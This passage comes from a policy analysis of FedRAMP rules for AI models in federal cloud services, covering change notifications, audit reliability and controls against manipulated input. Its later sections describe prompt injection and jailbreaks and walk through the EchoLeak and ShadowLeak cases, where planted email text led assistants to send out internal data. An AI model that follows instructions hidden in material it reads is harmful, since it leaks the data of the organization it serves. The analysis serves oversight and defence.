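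Even the protection against a swap depends on the provider's choices. SI-07 applies only to the software and information the provider specifies, which may not include the weights. CM-14 applies to software and firmware, so it may not cover the weights either, since a provider could reasonably classify them as data. An agency worried about tampering should check whether the provider's Security Decision Record lists the weights by name.

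Control CM-03(02) requires the provider to test and validate changes, and SA-11 requires testing by developers. If AWS included factual accuracy in those tests, the false model might fail them and never reach a customer. But neither control sets a standard of accuracy, so a provider can pass both with tests that only confirm that the model loads, responds and stays within its permissions. Another control in NIST's catalogue, SI-15, has a system check whether a program's output is consistent with what it should contain. NIST wrote it mainly to detect attacks, such as one that makes a database return records it shouldn't, and FedRAMP does not include it in the Class D baseline.

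When FedRAMP collects evidence, it excludes the output of generative models from "deterministic telemetry", its term for verifiable data about a system's state, because such output is not a factual record. A provider therefore cannot use a model's description of a server as a direct measurement of it. FedRAMP gives the agency no equivalent rule for the model's description of a witness statement.

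The false summary probably isn't a security incident either. The federal definition of an incident covers violations of law or security policy and events that endanger information or a system "without lawful authority". AWS had the right to release the model, and the model acted within its permissions. The agency could still treat the error as a serious failure, but only under its own rules.

### Whether a summary is "federal customer data"

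FedRAMP's definition of "federal customer data" covers what agencies "upload, store, or otherwise supply", which includes the witness statement. Read literally, the definition does not settle whether the summary counts. Bedrock produced the summary, so the agency did not supply it, but it is also not telemetry or similar metadata, which the definition excludes.

The gap has little effect on which machines the assessment covers. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the assessment to include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. The inference server handles the witness statement, so it is in scope whatever the status of the summary. The encryption, isolation and access controls that protect the statement will usually protect the summary too. A summary also repeats facts from the statement, so leaking it would leak some of the agency's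 own data.

Many summaries become federal customer data soon after the model generates them. This happens when the tool saves a summary in AWS storage, because the agency has then stored it there. It also happens when the analyst asks a follow-up question, because a chat tool typically sends the earlier conversation back to the model, so the agency supplies the summary as part of a new prompt.

The definition could matter when an attacker alters summaries on their way to the agency but not the original statements. FedRAMP's reporting rule applies to the confidentiality and integrity of federal customer data, and a provider might argue that no such data had changed. The argument is not strong, because the attacker has plainly interfered with an information system. An agency could still rule it out by contract, as FedRAMP notes that agencies can use contracts to require protection for additional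 data.

Labels can cause a similar problem. AWS warns customers never to put confidential information in tags or name fields, because it may use that text in billing or diagnostic logs. If the case-search tool labels each request with the witness's name, that name could end up in records that AWS treats as metadata. The assessment covers metadata only if it meets the same test of handling federal customer data or affecting its security.

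Even if FedRAMP added model outputs to the definition, the controls would only protect them from being disclosed, lost or altered. A false summary would still meet the standard for integrity if nobody had changed it since the model wrote it.

### How reliable the security finding is

An agency also needs to know how far to trust the tests of the controls. The 2026 rules require a Class D provider to have about 100 of its 409 controls tested every year and the rest at least once every three years. The next assessment must include any control with a negative finding. FedRAMP recommends testing every control each year but does not require it.

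The yearly list includes most of the controls that protect the witness statement in transit and in storage, such as IA-02, AC-03, SC-07, SC-08, SC-28, AU-12 and SI-07. It leaves out MA-05 (maintenance staff), PS-07 (outside personnel) and SC-04 (leaks through shared resources), so an assessor may test those only once every three years.

Providers may also use representative samples if they document and explain them. On Bedrock, an assessor might examine a few model deployment accounts and infer that the others are the same. That inference is reasonable if AWS creates all the accounts automatically from one template, but weaker if engineers configure them by hand.

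Two disputes about Microsoft suggest what can go wrong with controls that apply to the analyst's request. Both involve FedRAMP-authorized services from Microsoft, one of the three companies that host frontier models, though neither directly concerns Azure OpenAI.

#### Engineers in China

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China and elsewhere to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers could not access those systems directly, so Microsoft hired US-based "digital escorts" with security clearances. An engineer would describe a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the federal system. ProPublica found that escorts did not necessarily have the expertise to recognize a harmful command.

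ProPublica reported a week later that Microsoft had a similar arrangement for its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which holds a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used GCC. Microsoft replied that it had disclosed the escorts in its FedRAMP documentation, but declined to provide the documents or to confirm that they mentioned China. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers.

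If ProPublica's account is right, the escorts are an example of a measure that exists but may not work. MA-05(01) requires a technically qualified escort, and someone who pastes in commands without understanding them can hardly supervise the person who wrote them. The experts ProPublica quoted described an opportunity for spying but no known case of it. Still, the arrangement lasted about a decade at the Defense Department, and reporters brought it to public attention.

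Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud within days, its communications chief, Frank Shaw, announced in a post quoted by Windows Central. It then promised "similar steps" for GCC. ProPublica reported that the Defense Department later banned the practice for all its cloud vendors and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. Amazon told ProPublica that AWS does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts. Google said it has no escort program and that its staff on sensitive systems meet the government's citizenship and clearance requirements.

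#### The review of GCC High

The other dispute raises more doubt about FedRAMP's process. It concerns GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data that holds a High authorization. In 2026, ProPublica reported on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, using internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

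The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP. FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. An assessor needs the same information to trace the analyst's statement to a model and back. Microsoft found the request too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. They never got the detail they wanted, even for email. Members of the review team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail.

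After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the authorization process for Microsoft's GCC High suite in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team, which got through only two of the suite's many services. That team found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for and fixed flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. In its summary, FedRAMP noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

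Microsoft's independent assessors were Coalfire, which also assesses Google Cloud, and later Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in an official report. This may have brought some problems to light, but FedRAMP was also admitting that firms might hold back criticism of the clients who pay them.

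Kratos denies this account. It told ProPublica that it stands by its assessment, would never approve a product it could not fully examine, and received all the diagrams that FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to answer. GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It also says that an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding.

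Microsoft rejects the criticism too. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review of GCC High "comprehensive and exhaustive". He wrote that plans to fix remaining problems are a normal part of an authorization, and that agencies' technology chiefs can read the full package. He did not address the reviewers' stated lack of confidence or the missing diagrams. John Bergin, who handled the matter for Microsoft, was more open about the diagrams, telling ProPublica, "There was always something missing because there was no standard."

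Bergin may be right about the lack of a standard, and much of ProPublica's account relies on anonymous sources. But FedRAMP's internal summary is strong evidence, because the team that wrote it had examined the product and FedRAMP had good reason to want the case closed. The summary supports the view that a service can receive a High authorization while important questions about its encryption remain open. It doesn't show that Azure OpenAI has the same problem, because that service went through a separate authorization. The evidence on Amazon and Google is more favourable.

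The 2026 rules may make such cases easier to see. In guidance on a preview version of its website, FedRAMP asks assessors to report what they examined, where the evidence fell short and what remained in dispute, and the provider has to include those summaries in its package. Assessors still have to be willing to criticize a client that pays them.

FedRAMP also now defines its job more narrowly. GSA describes the job as making sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves, and told ProPublica that FedRAMP does not judge whether a service is secure enough. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, objected that the public expects FedRAMP to protect their data. GSA's description fits the legal division between a FedRAMP authorization and an agency's ATO, but it depends on agencies being able to study a long technical package and question the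 provider. ProPublica found that they often lack the staff to do so, and FedRAMP itself has only about two dozen employees.

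## How new models enter a service that is already authorized

Developers release new models every few months, while an independent assessor examines a certified cloud service about once a year. Most new models therefore reach agencies between assessments, under FedRAMP's rules for changing a certified service. A provider that has adopted the 2026 rules can usually add the model first and tell its agency customers afterwards.

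### The types of change

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of the Consolidated Rules, has providers classify changes by answering a series of questions. The provider first asks whether a change is significant, meaning "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". If it is, the provider asks, in order, whether it would move the whole service to another class, whether it is routine and recurring, and whether it is transformative. A significant change that is none of these is adaptive.

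| Type of change | What it covers | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Class change | a change likely to move the whole service to another class | get a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | regular upkeep, such as patches, firewall rules and extra capacity | nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices |
| Transformative | substantive potential security risks that need assessment in depth | give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after verifying the change |
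| Adaptive | any other significant change | give notice within 10 business days after finishing |

FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive. It describes transformative changes as rare, though the largest cloud providers may make several a year.

Two of its examples classify AI changes by how they affect federal customer data. "Adding models to existing approved AI services" is an adaptive change, provided that it does not expose the data to new services. A new AI capability is a transformative change if it affects the data in a different way, such as by bringing in a third-party service or training on the data.

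When AWS adds a new Claude model to Bedrock in an account that AWS runs itself, an agency's prompts take the same path as before, so the change is adaptive. If AWS instead began forwarding prompts to Anthropic's own servers, the data would reach a new service and the change would probably be transformative, even if the model were the same.

The examples are guidance, and providers still have to judge each change. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP warned that providers must not use its examples as a checklist. That draft had no AI examples. FedRAMP added both later, and they were already in its *Significant Change Notifications*, the version before the 2026 rules.

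FedRAMP also changed the definitions. Its first draft of the rule, from April 2025, defined a transformative change as one that adds, replaces or removes major components and functionality. A provider would have had trouble arguing that the model is a minor component of an AI service. The current definition is based on security risk instead, and the AI example makes it easy to treat a new model as adaptive.

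### The earlier procedure

Under the earlier procedure, a provider needed an agency official's approval before making an adaptive change. FedRAMP included this procedure in a playbook on continuous monitoring, which replaced nine separate documents, according to FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025). The steps remain available for reference in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*:

1. The provider met the agency's authorizing official and presented an analysis of the change's effect on security.
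2. The provider wrote a formal request, and an independent assessor wrote a plan for testing the change.
3. The official reviewed both documents and decided whether to approve them.
4. The provider made the change, and the assessor tested it and reported the results.
5. The official decided whether the result was acceptable. If it was not, the provider had to fix the problem or go back to the previous version.

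For a small adaptive change, an official could accept a letter from the assessor instead of the full test plan and report. A provider with many agency customers could have some of them vote on its requests. According to the National Law Review, an agency could suspend or revoke the authorization if a provider failed to request approval for a change.

The earlier procedure already classified adding new models to an approved AI service as an adaptive change. Since 2026, providers no longer need anyone's approval or an assessor to make an adaptive change. The provider chooses the category itself and records its reasoning, which FedRAMP can ask to see.

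A provider that follows the 2026 rules can add a model to a certified service without any federal official examining it, so a company's announcement that a model is "approved" may not mean that an official has examined it.

### A model swap in March 2027

If a provider that has adopted the rules finishes replacing a model with its successor on Monday 1 March 2027, it must notify FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service within ten business days, by Monday 15 March. An agency could use the new model for two weeks before the notice arrives.

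FedRAMP's AI example refers to "adding" models, whereas this provider replaced one. The change is probably still adaptive, since FedRAMP also lists replacing a like-for-like component as adaptive. But replacing the model means the provider decides when agencies switch. If it had kept the old model available alongside the successor, each agency could have tested the new one and switched when it was ready.

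For a transformative change that started on the same day, the provider would need to send a first notice in mid-January and a second, with final plans, in mid-February. It would send another notice within five business days of finishing the change, and one more within five business days of completing its checks. It would have 30 business days to update its user documentation. If the change involves security decisions that need human judgment, FedRAMP recommends that an independent assessor review it before it starts.

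### What the notice contains

Every notice has to include:

- the service's FedRAMP ID;
- the assessor's name, if one took part;
- any related vulnerability;
- the type of change, and why the provider chose that type;
- a short description;
- the reason for the change;
- the effect on customers, including anything they need to configure;
- the plan and timeline, including how the provider will verify the affected controls;
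- a copy of the business or security impact analysis;
- the name and title of the person who approved the change.

For an adaptive change, the provider adds a summary of any new risks or vulnerabilities it has found.

None of these items is an evaluation of the model, so a notice can be complete without saying anything about the model's behaviour. The provider does not have to report how often the model makes factual errors, how it responds to attempts to manipulate it, or how it compares with the model it replaces, nor attach the system card, the developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults. A careful provider might discuss some of this in its impact analysis or its summary of new risks, and it may include anything else it considers relevant.

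FedRAMP (2026) also published a template for the machine-readable version of the notice. The template requires only three fields: a link to the overview of the certification package, the type of change and the description. It has no field for the approver or the summary of new risks, although the rules require both. Software that checks a notice only against the template would accept one that leaves out most of the required content.

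An agency may also need the notices to understand the rest of the certification package. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (March 2026) announced that Class D providers would have to update their packages with significant changes twice a year. FedRAMP had proposed 30 days after each change. A package could therefore describe a model that the provider replaced months earlier. Providers must keep the past 12 months of notices with their certification data, so an agency can work out what has changed since the package was last updated.

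### When the rules apply and who has adopted them

Like the 2026 rules in general, the change rules have been optional since July 2026 and become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Rev5 services, which include the Class D services at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, then have a grace period until 1 June 2027. A provider that adopts the rules late might therefore still be using the approval procedure on the date of the March example.

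Some providers could have switched earlier. In February 2026, FedRAMP opened an optional version of the process to all Rev5 providers, aiming for most of them to adopt it by the end of the year (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). But according to FedRAMP's *Rev5 Balance Improvement Releases*, a provider first had to get agreement from all its active agency customers, which would have been much harder for a large cloud company than for a firm with two or three agencies.

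Public evidence does not show that any of the three companies has adopted the rules early for its Class D services. AWS's list of certified services directs readers to a separate page on Significant Change Notifications. That suggests AWS uses the process or is preparing to, but gives no start date. The timing of its model announcements is also ambiguous. Approval of GPT-OSS in GovCloud took eight weeks, which seems long if AWS only had to send a notice. But the delay may have come from the Defense Department's approval, which AWS announced at the same time and which FedRAMP's change rules do not govern.

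Google Cloud's FedRAMP overview has an entry for "CR26 Public Information". CR26 is FedRAMP's abbreviation for its 2026 rules, so the entry suggests that Google has begun to adopt them, though it doesn't show which parts. Google may already send change notices for the Gemini for Government features that hold only a 20x certification, because FedRAMP required an earlier version of the notice process in the 20x pilot. Microsoft's position is unclear. Agencies can check a provider's package, which must document how the provider sends the notices if it has adopted the rules.

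### Cases that fit the categories poorly

Under FedRAMP's example, switching to a much more capable model with the same data path is an adaptive change. But one of FedRAMP's tests for a transformative change is whether it alters the service's risk profile, and a more capable model might do that. An agency may have judged a tool safe partly because the old model could not complete long tasks without help. FedRAMP does not say which to follow when the test and the example conflict, and a provider has an incentive to choose the adaptive category, which involves less work and no waiting.

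An update that keeps the model's name, such as Microsoft's second version of GPT-4o in Azure Government, is harder to classify. A provider could treat a new version as an added model and send a notice, or treat a small update as one of the "normal fixes and improvements" that FedRAMP counts as routine. In the second case, agencies would get no notice under these rules and might learn of the update only when their results changed.

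FedRAMP defines drift as changes to information resources that cause deviations from their "intended and assessed state", and gives changes to configurations and deployed software as common forms. Altering a model's weights without permission would be drift. A planned update is less clear, because the new version differs from what the assessor saw but is what the provider intended. A model can also become less reliable without drift in FedRAMP's sense. If an agency starts using a new kind of form that the model reads badly, the model's summaries will get worse even though the provider has changed nothing.

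Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. Introducing this feature for agencies is probably a transformative change, since FedRAMP lists training on federal customer data as an example of one. Once the feature is part of the certified service, an agency that fine-tunes a model is changing its own system and has to handle that change under its own ATO. A provider that wanted to train its general models on agencies' prompts would have to give the two advance notices. The change rules do not require the provider to get the agencies' consent, so an agency that wants a veto needs one in its contract or in some other law.

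Changes to a system prompt or a content filter may not require notice. In a chat product, the provider often writes the system prompt, and a few new sentences in it can change how the model treats a whole subject. The provider could reasonably decide that such a change is not significant, and so needs no notice, because it does not affect the system's security or privacy. It could also classify a new filter threshold as routine tuning. If the agency wrote the system prompt for its own application, FedRAMP's rules do not apply to the change.

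New agent features are more likely to qualify as transformative. An agent that can search a case database and send emails handles federal data differently from a model that only returns text, so the provider should give notice in advance. But later changes to the feature may be adaptive. Once the agent feature is certified, the provider can give it a more capable model under the ordinary example for new models, and the agent may then succeed at actions it used to get wrong.

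FedRAMP gives examples for adding models but none for retiring them. Earlier guidance counted removing system components as a significant change. Under the current rules, a provider would probably class retiring one model among many as an adaptive change, and could then report it afterward. But providers have good commercial reasons to announce retirements in advance, as Microsoft did for the first version of GPT-4o in Azure Government. Even with notice, an agency that spent months testing a model loses much of the value of that work when the model is retired.

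### Why FedRAMP chose a light rule

FedRAMP argues mainly that approvals were keeping agencies on older products. Its 2025 draft called the old process a "devastating bottleneck" that also raised costs and led companies to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP (2025) later blamed a few overburdened agency security teams for delaying changes that the whole government could have used. It quoted an estimate from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that change requests took 4 to 12 months. The group's members wanted faster approvals, so the estimate may be high. But OMB's 2024 memorandum also told FedRAMP to let providers deploy changes without advance approval for each one.

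Delays of that length are especially harmful for AI. Microsoft scheduled the first version of GPT-4o for retirement from Azure Government about 22 months after its release in May 2024, so a 12-month wait would have taken up more than half of that time. Amazon's record also fits FedRAMP's account, since the first Claude models that AWS announced as approved, in May 2025, predated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The public record does not show how much of that lag came from FedRAMP's procedure. According to an industry commentary published by MeriTalk, the new approach should let providers "rapidly deploy AI updates" without long approvals.

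The main objection is that a new model can change a service's risk even when every data flow stays the same. In the case-search tool, a new model could receive the witness statement in the same way as the old one but invent more details, or be more likely to follow an instruction hidden in the statement. FedRAMP's example treats the model as a part that processes data, but many agencies are mainly buying the model's judgment about what to write.

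I think the objection is right about the risk but less convincing as an argument for bringing back the old procedure. The old change request contained almost the same ten items as the new notice, and neither required a model evaluation. An official could ask for one but might not have had the time or expertise to judge it. The old procedure could therefore delay a model for months without anyone testing how it behaved. An older model isn't necessarily safer, and keeping one in use while a better version waits for approval has its own risks.

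Agencies lost the old procedure, under which an official could ask questions and refuse before the model went live, and an independent assessor normally checked the result. In its 2025 draft, FedRAMP also encouraged providers to opt agencies out of transformative changes automatically where possible, but it left that recommendation out of the 2026 rules.

How much the loss of approvals matters depends mostly on whether agencies control when they switch models. Notice after the fact is reasonable when a provider adds a model and keeps the old one running, because agencies can test the new one before switching. It is much harder to defend when the provider replaces a model that agencies are already using. FedRAMP could reduce the problem without restoring approvals by requiring advance notice of replacements and a link to the new model's system card. Until it does, agencies can negotiate those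 terms themselves. FedRAMP said in the 2025 draft that its change rules would not override stricter agreements between an agency and a provider.

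## Resistance to manipulated input

A replacement model may be easier to trick than the one before it. The two common ways to trick a hosted model both use ordinary text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as an instruction. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An injection usually harms the user or the user's organization, while a jailbreak, if it harms anyone, is more likely to harm someone outside the system.

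Both attacks fall between ordinary security and model behaviour. If the witness statement in the case-search tool contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may follow that sentence instead of the agency's instructions, even when the sign-in, permission and encryption controls all work as they should. The model receives the instructions and the statement as one run of text and has no fully reliable way to tell which words to follow.

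Older software has a related problem. If a program builds a command from an attacker's input without encoding it properly, the input can "cause the data to be interpreted as control information", according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, which describes a NIST control. Programmers can fix this in database commands, whose strict grammar lets them mark the input as data. Plain English has no such grammar. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, which makes an injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

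### What the controls require

Four controls in the Class D baseline might cover these attacks: SI-10 on input validation, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, CA-8 on penetration testing and SA-11 on developer testing. None of them mentions models or prompts, so what they cover depends on how providers and assessors interpret them.

SI-10 requires the provider to check the validity of certain inputs, but leaves a blank where those inputs would be named. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* gives NIST's explanation that a valid input matches a specification for properties such as character set, length and numerical range. In NIST's example, a field for numbers from 1 to 100 should reject "387" and "abc". A witness statement has no such specification, and a hostile sentence in it is still valid English. NIST also mentions "semantics", so an assessor could argue that the provider should check what a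 prompt means, though that would stretch the control well beyond NIST's example of a number field.

FedRAMP's High baseline used to add the instruction "Validate all information inputs and document any exceptions" to SI-10, according to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*. A provider that didn't check the text of prompts would arguably have had to record that as an exception. FedRAMP proposed no change to SI-10 when it asked for comments on this family of controls, but its current guidance has no entry for the control, so the instruction appears to have lapsed. A provider may now be able to list the technical fields of a request as the inputs it validates and leave out the prompt.

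Under the older process for RA-5, providers scanned their operating systems, web applications and databases every month, and an independent assessor did so once a year. These scans would not detect a model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email or to invent details.

FedRAMP's new rules, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), define detection more broadly, as all efforts to find weaknesses, "NOT limited to traditional vulnerability scanning or testing". FedRAMP acknowledges there that its earlier guidance generally covered only "CVE-type" flaws, the kind numbered in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

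They also recommend that providers automatically run detection on samples of anything new or significantly changed, which presumably includes a newly added model. But this is not a requirement, and FedRAMP doesn't specify what to run. One provider might send each new model thousands of hostile prompts while another scans only the server software around it, and both could say they had followed the recommendation.

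An enhancement of RA-5 requires a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. For AI products, this may be more useful than vulnerability scans, since independent researchers have found some of the best-known injection flaws.

CA-8 seems the most natural place for hostile prompts, because a penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in. NIST's text requires testing of "organization-defined" systems or components, so the provider fills in the scope. FedRAMP's own guidance used to narrow that choice. Version 3, which FedRAMP (2022) published five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, lists six mandatory routes of attack:

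- from outside to the provider's own staff, by phishing;
- from the internet to the cloud service;
- from a customer's account to the provider's management systems;
- from one customer's account to another's;
- from a mobile app to the service;
- from software on a customer's device to the service.

None of these concerns a model or a prompt. Assessors could add routes they thought appropriate, and one of the listed threats, "abuse of services", is broad enough to include hostile prompts. The provider had to be willing to consider such additions. If the assessor and provider could not agree, a federal official could decide that the test was necessary.

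In a draft of version 4, FedRAMP (2024) added requirements for red teaming. In conventional security, a red team imitates a real attacker against an organization's defences, while AI developers use the term for people who try to make a model misbehave. A FedRAMP document that mentions a red team is therefore not evidence that anyone attacked the model.

The fixed list of attack types seems to matter less under the 2026 rules. FedRAMP now treats penetration testing as one form of vulnerability detection. According to *FedRAMP penetration testing requirements*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, the provider defines the scope based on its authorization boundary, and no single guidance document imposes such a list. This gives providers more freedom to decide whether to test their models, so an agency has to read the test plan to find out whether the models were included.

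SA-11 applies to developers, and a service like Claude on Bedrock has two, AWS and Anthropic. AWS holds the certification, so its tests clearly count. Anthropic may have tested the model much more heavily against prompt injection, and an assessor could ask for those results. FedRAMP's guidance has no entry for SA-11, so the provider and the assessor must decide whether Anthropic's results belong in the package.

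### Two attacks under FedRAMP's definitions

FedRAMP's definitions treat two kinds of attack quite differently. In the first, for example, an AI assistant reads an outsider's email, follows an instruction in it and sends agency documents to the outsider. In the second, an agency employee gets a model to write prohibited text, such as instructions for a crime.

FedRAMP takes its definition of a vulnerability from federal law. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat the controls protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability against an "unauthorized effort". The assistant's susceptibility to the email's instructions fits this definition because it is an attribute of software that let an outsider get around the agency's access rules. FedRAMP adds that the term includes all other potential weaknesses in protection,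 whether intentional or not.

The leak is also an incident, and a "FedRAMP reportable incident" because it exposed federal customer data.

The jailbreak fits these definitions poorly. The employee had permission to use the model, and nobody stole or altered any data. The model's training to refuse protects the public from misuse, not the information in the system, so bypassing it probably doesn't reveal a vulnerability in FedRAMP's sense. It may still be an incident, since the federal definition also covers violations of "acceptable use policies", and the employee has probably broken one. But the provider doesn't have to report it to FedRAMP, because the confidentiality and integrity of federal customer data are intact. A jailbreak that made the model reveal another user's documents would be reportable because it would breach their confidentiality.

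Responsibility for the leak also depends on who built the assistant. If an agency built it on Bedrock and let it send email, the leak could happen entirely within the agency's system. AWS might see only a normal request and a normal response, and the agency would have to handle the incident itself. A provider that built the whole assistant, including its access to email and files, would find it much harder to argue that the failure happened outside its system.

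The provider rates an incident's effect on agencies from N1 to N5, and the rating determines how quickly it must report the incident. If it does not promptly estimate a rating, it must treat the incident as N5. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* kept the reporting deadlines FedRAMP had proposed in the spring. The vulnerability rules use the same scale to set targets for reducing a flaw. The table gives the Class D reporting deadlines, along with the targets for flaws that attackers can probably exploit and can reach from the internet.

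| Rating | Likely effect | First incident report due | Target for reducing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | minimal, at one or more agencies | 1 hour | during routine operations |
| N2 | narrow, at one or more agencies | 1 hour | 24 days |
| N3 | disruptive, at one agency | 15 minutes | 8 days |
| N4 | debilitating at one agency, or disruptive at several | 15 minutes | 2 days |
| N5 | debilitating at several agencies | 15 minutes | 12 hours |

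If the assistant sent out one witness statement, the effect would probably be narrow, which FedRAMP defines as compromising an "extremely limited amount and type" of data. The provider would have an hour to report it. If the assistant sent out large amounts of one agency's email, the effect would be disruptive and the provider would have 15 minutes. The time limit starts only after the provider decides that the incident is reportable, which it must do promptly. For existing Rev5 services, the incident rules follow the same timetable as the change rules.

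A flaw that nobody has exploited usually falls outside these reporting deadlines. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, the 2026 rules no longer require providers to report a "potential" loss. If a researcher shows that an injection could extract agency data, but no agency has lost any, the provider still has to manage the vulnerability but probably doesn't have to report an incident.

### EchoLeak

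The best-documented case of this kind is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software and is a different product from Azure OpenAI. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot send out an organization's internal information by emailing someone there, even if the recipient didn't click on anything. *EchoLeak*, a 2025 paper on the flaw, describes it in its subtitle as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

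Copilot was designed to read many kinds of data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* adds chat histories. Copilot has a strict permissions system, but the attack made the assistant misuse access it legitimately had.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes EchoLeak as a combination of an outsider's email, access to the organization's content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a way for a request to leave the system. Only the third concerns model behaviour. Ordinary controls, including least privilege (AC-06) and the limits on outgoing traffic in SC-07, apply to the others. A provider can therefore reduce the damage from injections even if its model remains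 susceptible to them.

Microsoft handled the flaw as a conventional vulnerability. Its CVE entry, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes "AI command injection" that let an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. The entry rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. It also places the flaw in an established category of injection weaknesses, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

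Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. This is encouraging, but it depends largely on what Microsoft could detect.

It is unclear whether EchoLeak affected government versions of Copilot. The CVE entry lists only "Microsoft 365 Copilot", without distinguishing commercial from government versions. If the versions shared code, the government ones probably had the flaw too, but differences in features or settings might have protected them. An agency that used Copilot at the time would need to ask Microsoft.

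Microsoft reserved the CVE number for the flaw on 9 April 2025, at least three weeks before the fix. FedRAMP's older rule gave providers 30 days to mitigate a high-risk flaw. Under the 2026 targets for Class D, a flaw that could expose large amounts of data at several agencies would rate N4, with a target of two days. These dates give only a rough idea of how the new targets might apply to such a flaw, because Microsoft may have reduced the risk before the final fix, and the targets are recommendations that run from when the provider evaluates the flaw. Still, the targets would put a provider under considerably more pressure than the older rule did.

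*Compositional Threat Analysis* also covers Shadowleak, a similar flaw from the same year as EchoLeak, in which an email could cause ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to send out data from a user's inbox. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no public evidence of victims. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. In a case like this, an agency depends on its provider to notice the leak, and a 15-minute deadline is of little use until someone notices it.

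### Failure rates and the number of attempts

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, a specific flaw, but a model's general tendency to follow hostile text varies by degree. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of hostile attempts that work. This rate means little without knowing how the test was designed, especially how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt after a failure, and whether content filters were on.

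An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose an attack on some model works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. A developer could honestly report either 1% or 63% for the same model. Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than this calculation predicts.

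A small test also gives little information about a low failure rate. If an assessor tries 50 hostile prompts and none works, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would resist all 50 prompts about 60% of the time and fail at least once about 40% of the time, so two assessors could reach opposite findings on the same model by chance.

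Larger standard tests exist. *AgentRedBench* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that connect to online business software, and it cites earlier benchmarks, such as AgentDojo and WASP, that test resistance to prompt injection. An assessor could use or adapt these tests, but none of the four controls requires a provider to measure how often attacks on its models succeed, and none sets an acceptable rate.

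### Whether the existing controls are enough

Some practitioners think assessors already have the controls they need. Precision Federal's *NIST 800-53 controls for LLM systems*, a contractor's blog post, acknowledges that NIST's catalogue does not name prompt injection or similar failures, but argues that they all map to existing controls "if you know where to look". It adds that most assessors have not yet learned how implementing the controls differs for language models. The audit firm Schellman, in *Vulnerabilities in GenAI and how pen testing can help*, treats malicious prompt injection as a possible attack route that a penetration test can cover. Both firms sell related services, so they have some commercial interest in this view.

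FedRAMP's texts support expecting providers to test for prompt injections that expose data. Such a weakness meets the definition of a vulnerability, and providers must look for vulnerabilities by appropriate means. A provider that hosts an assistant with access to agency email and never tests it with hostile text would struggle to justify its methods as appropriate. The argument is much weaker for jailbreaks that only produce prohibited text, since that text does not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything in the system.

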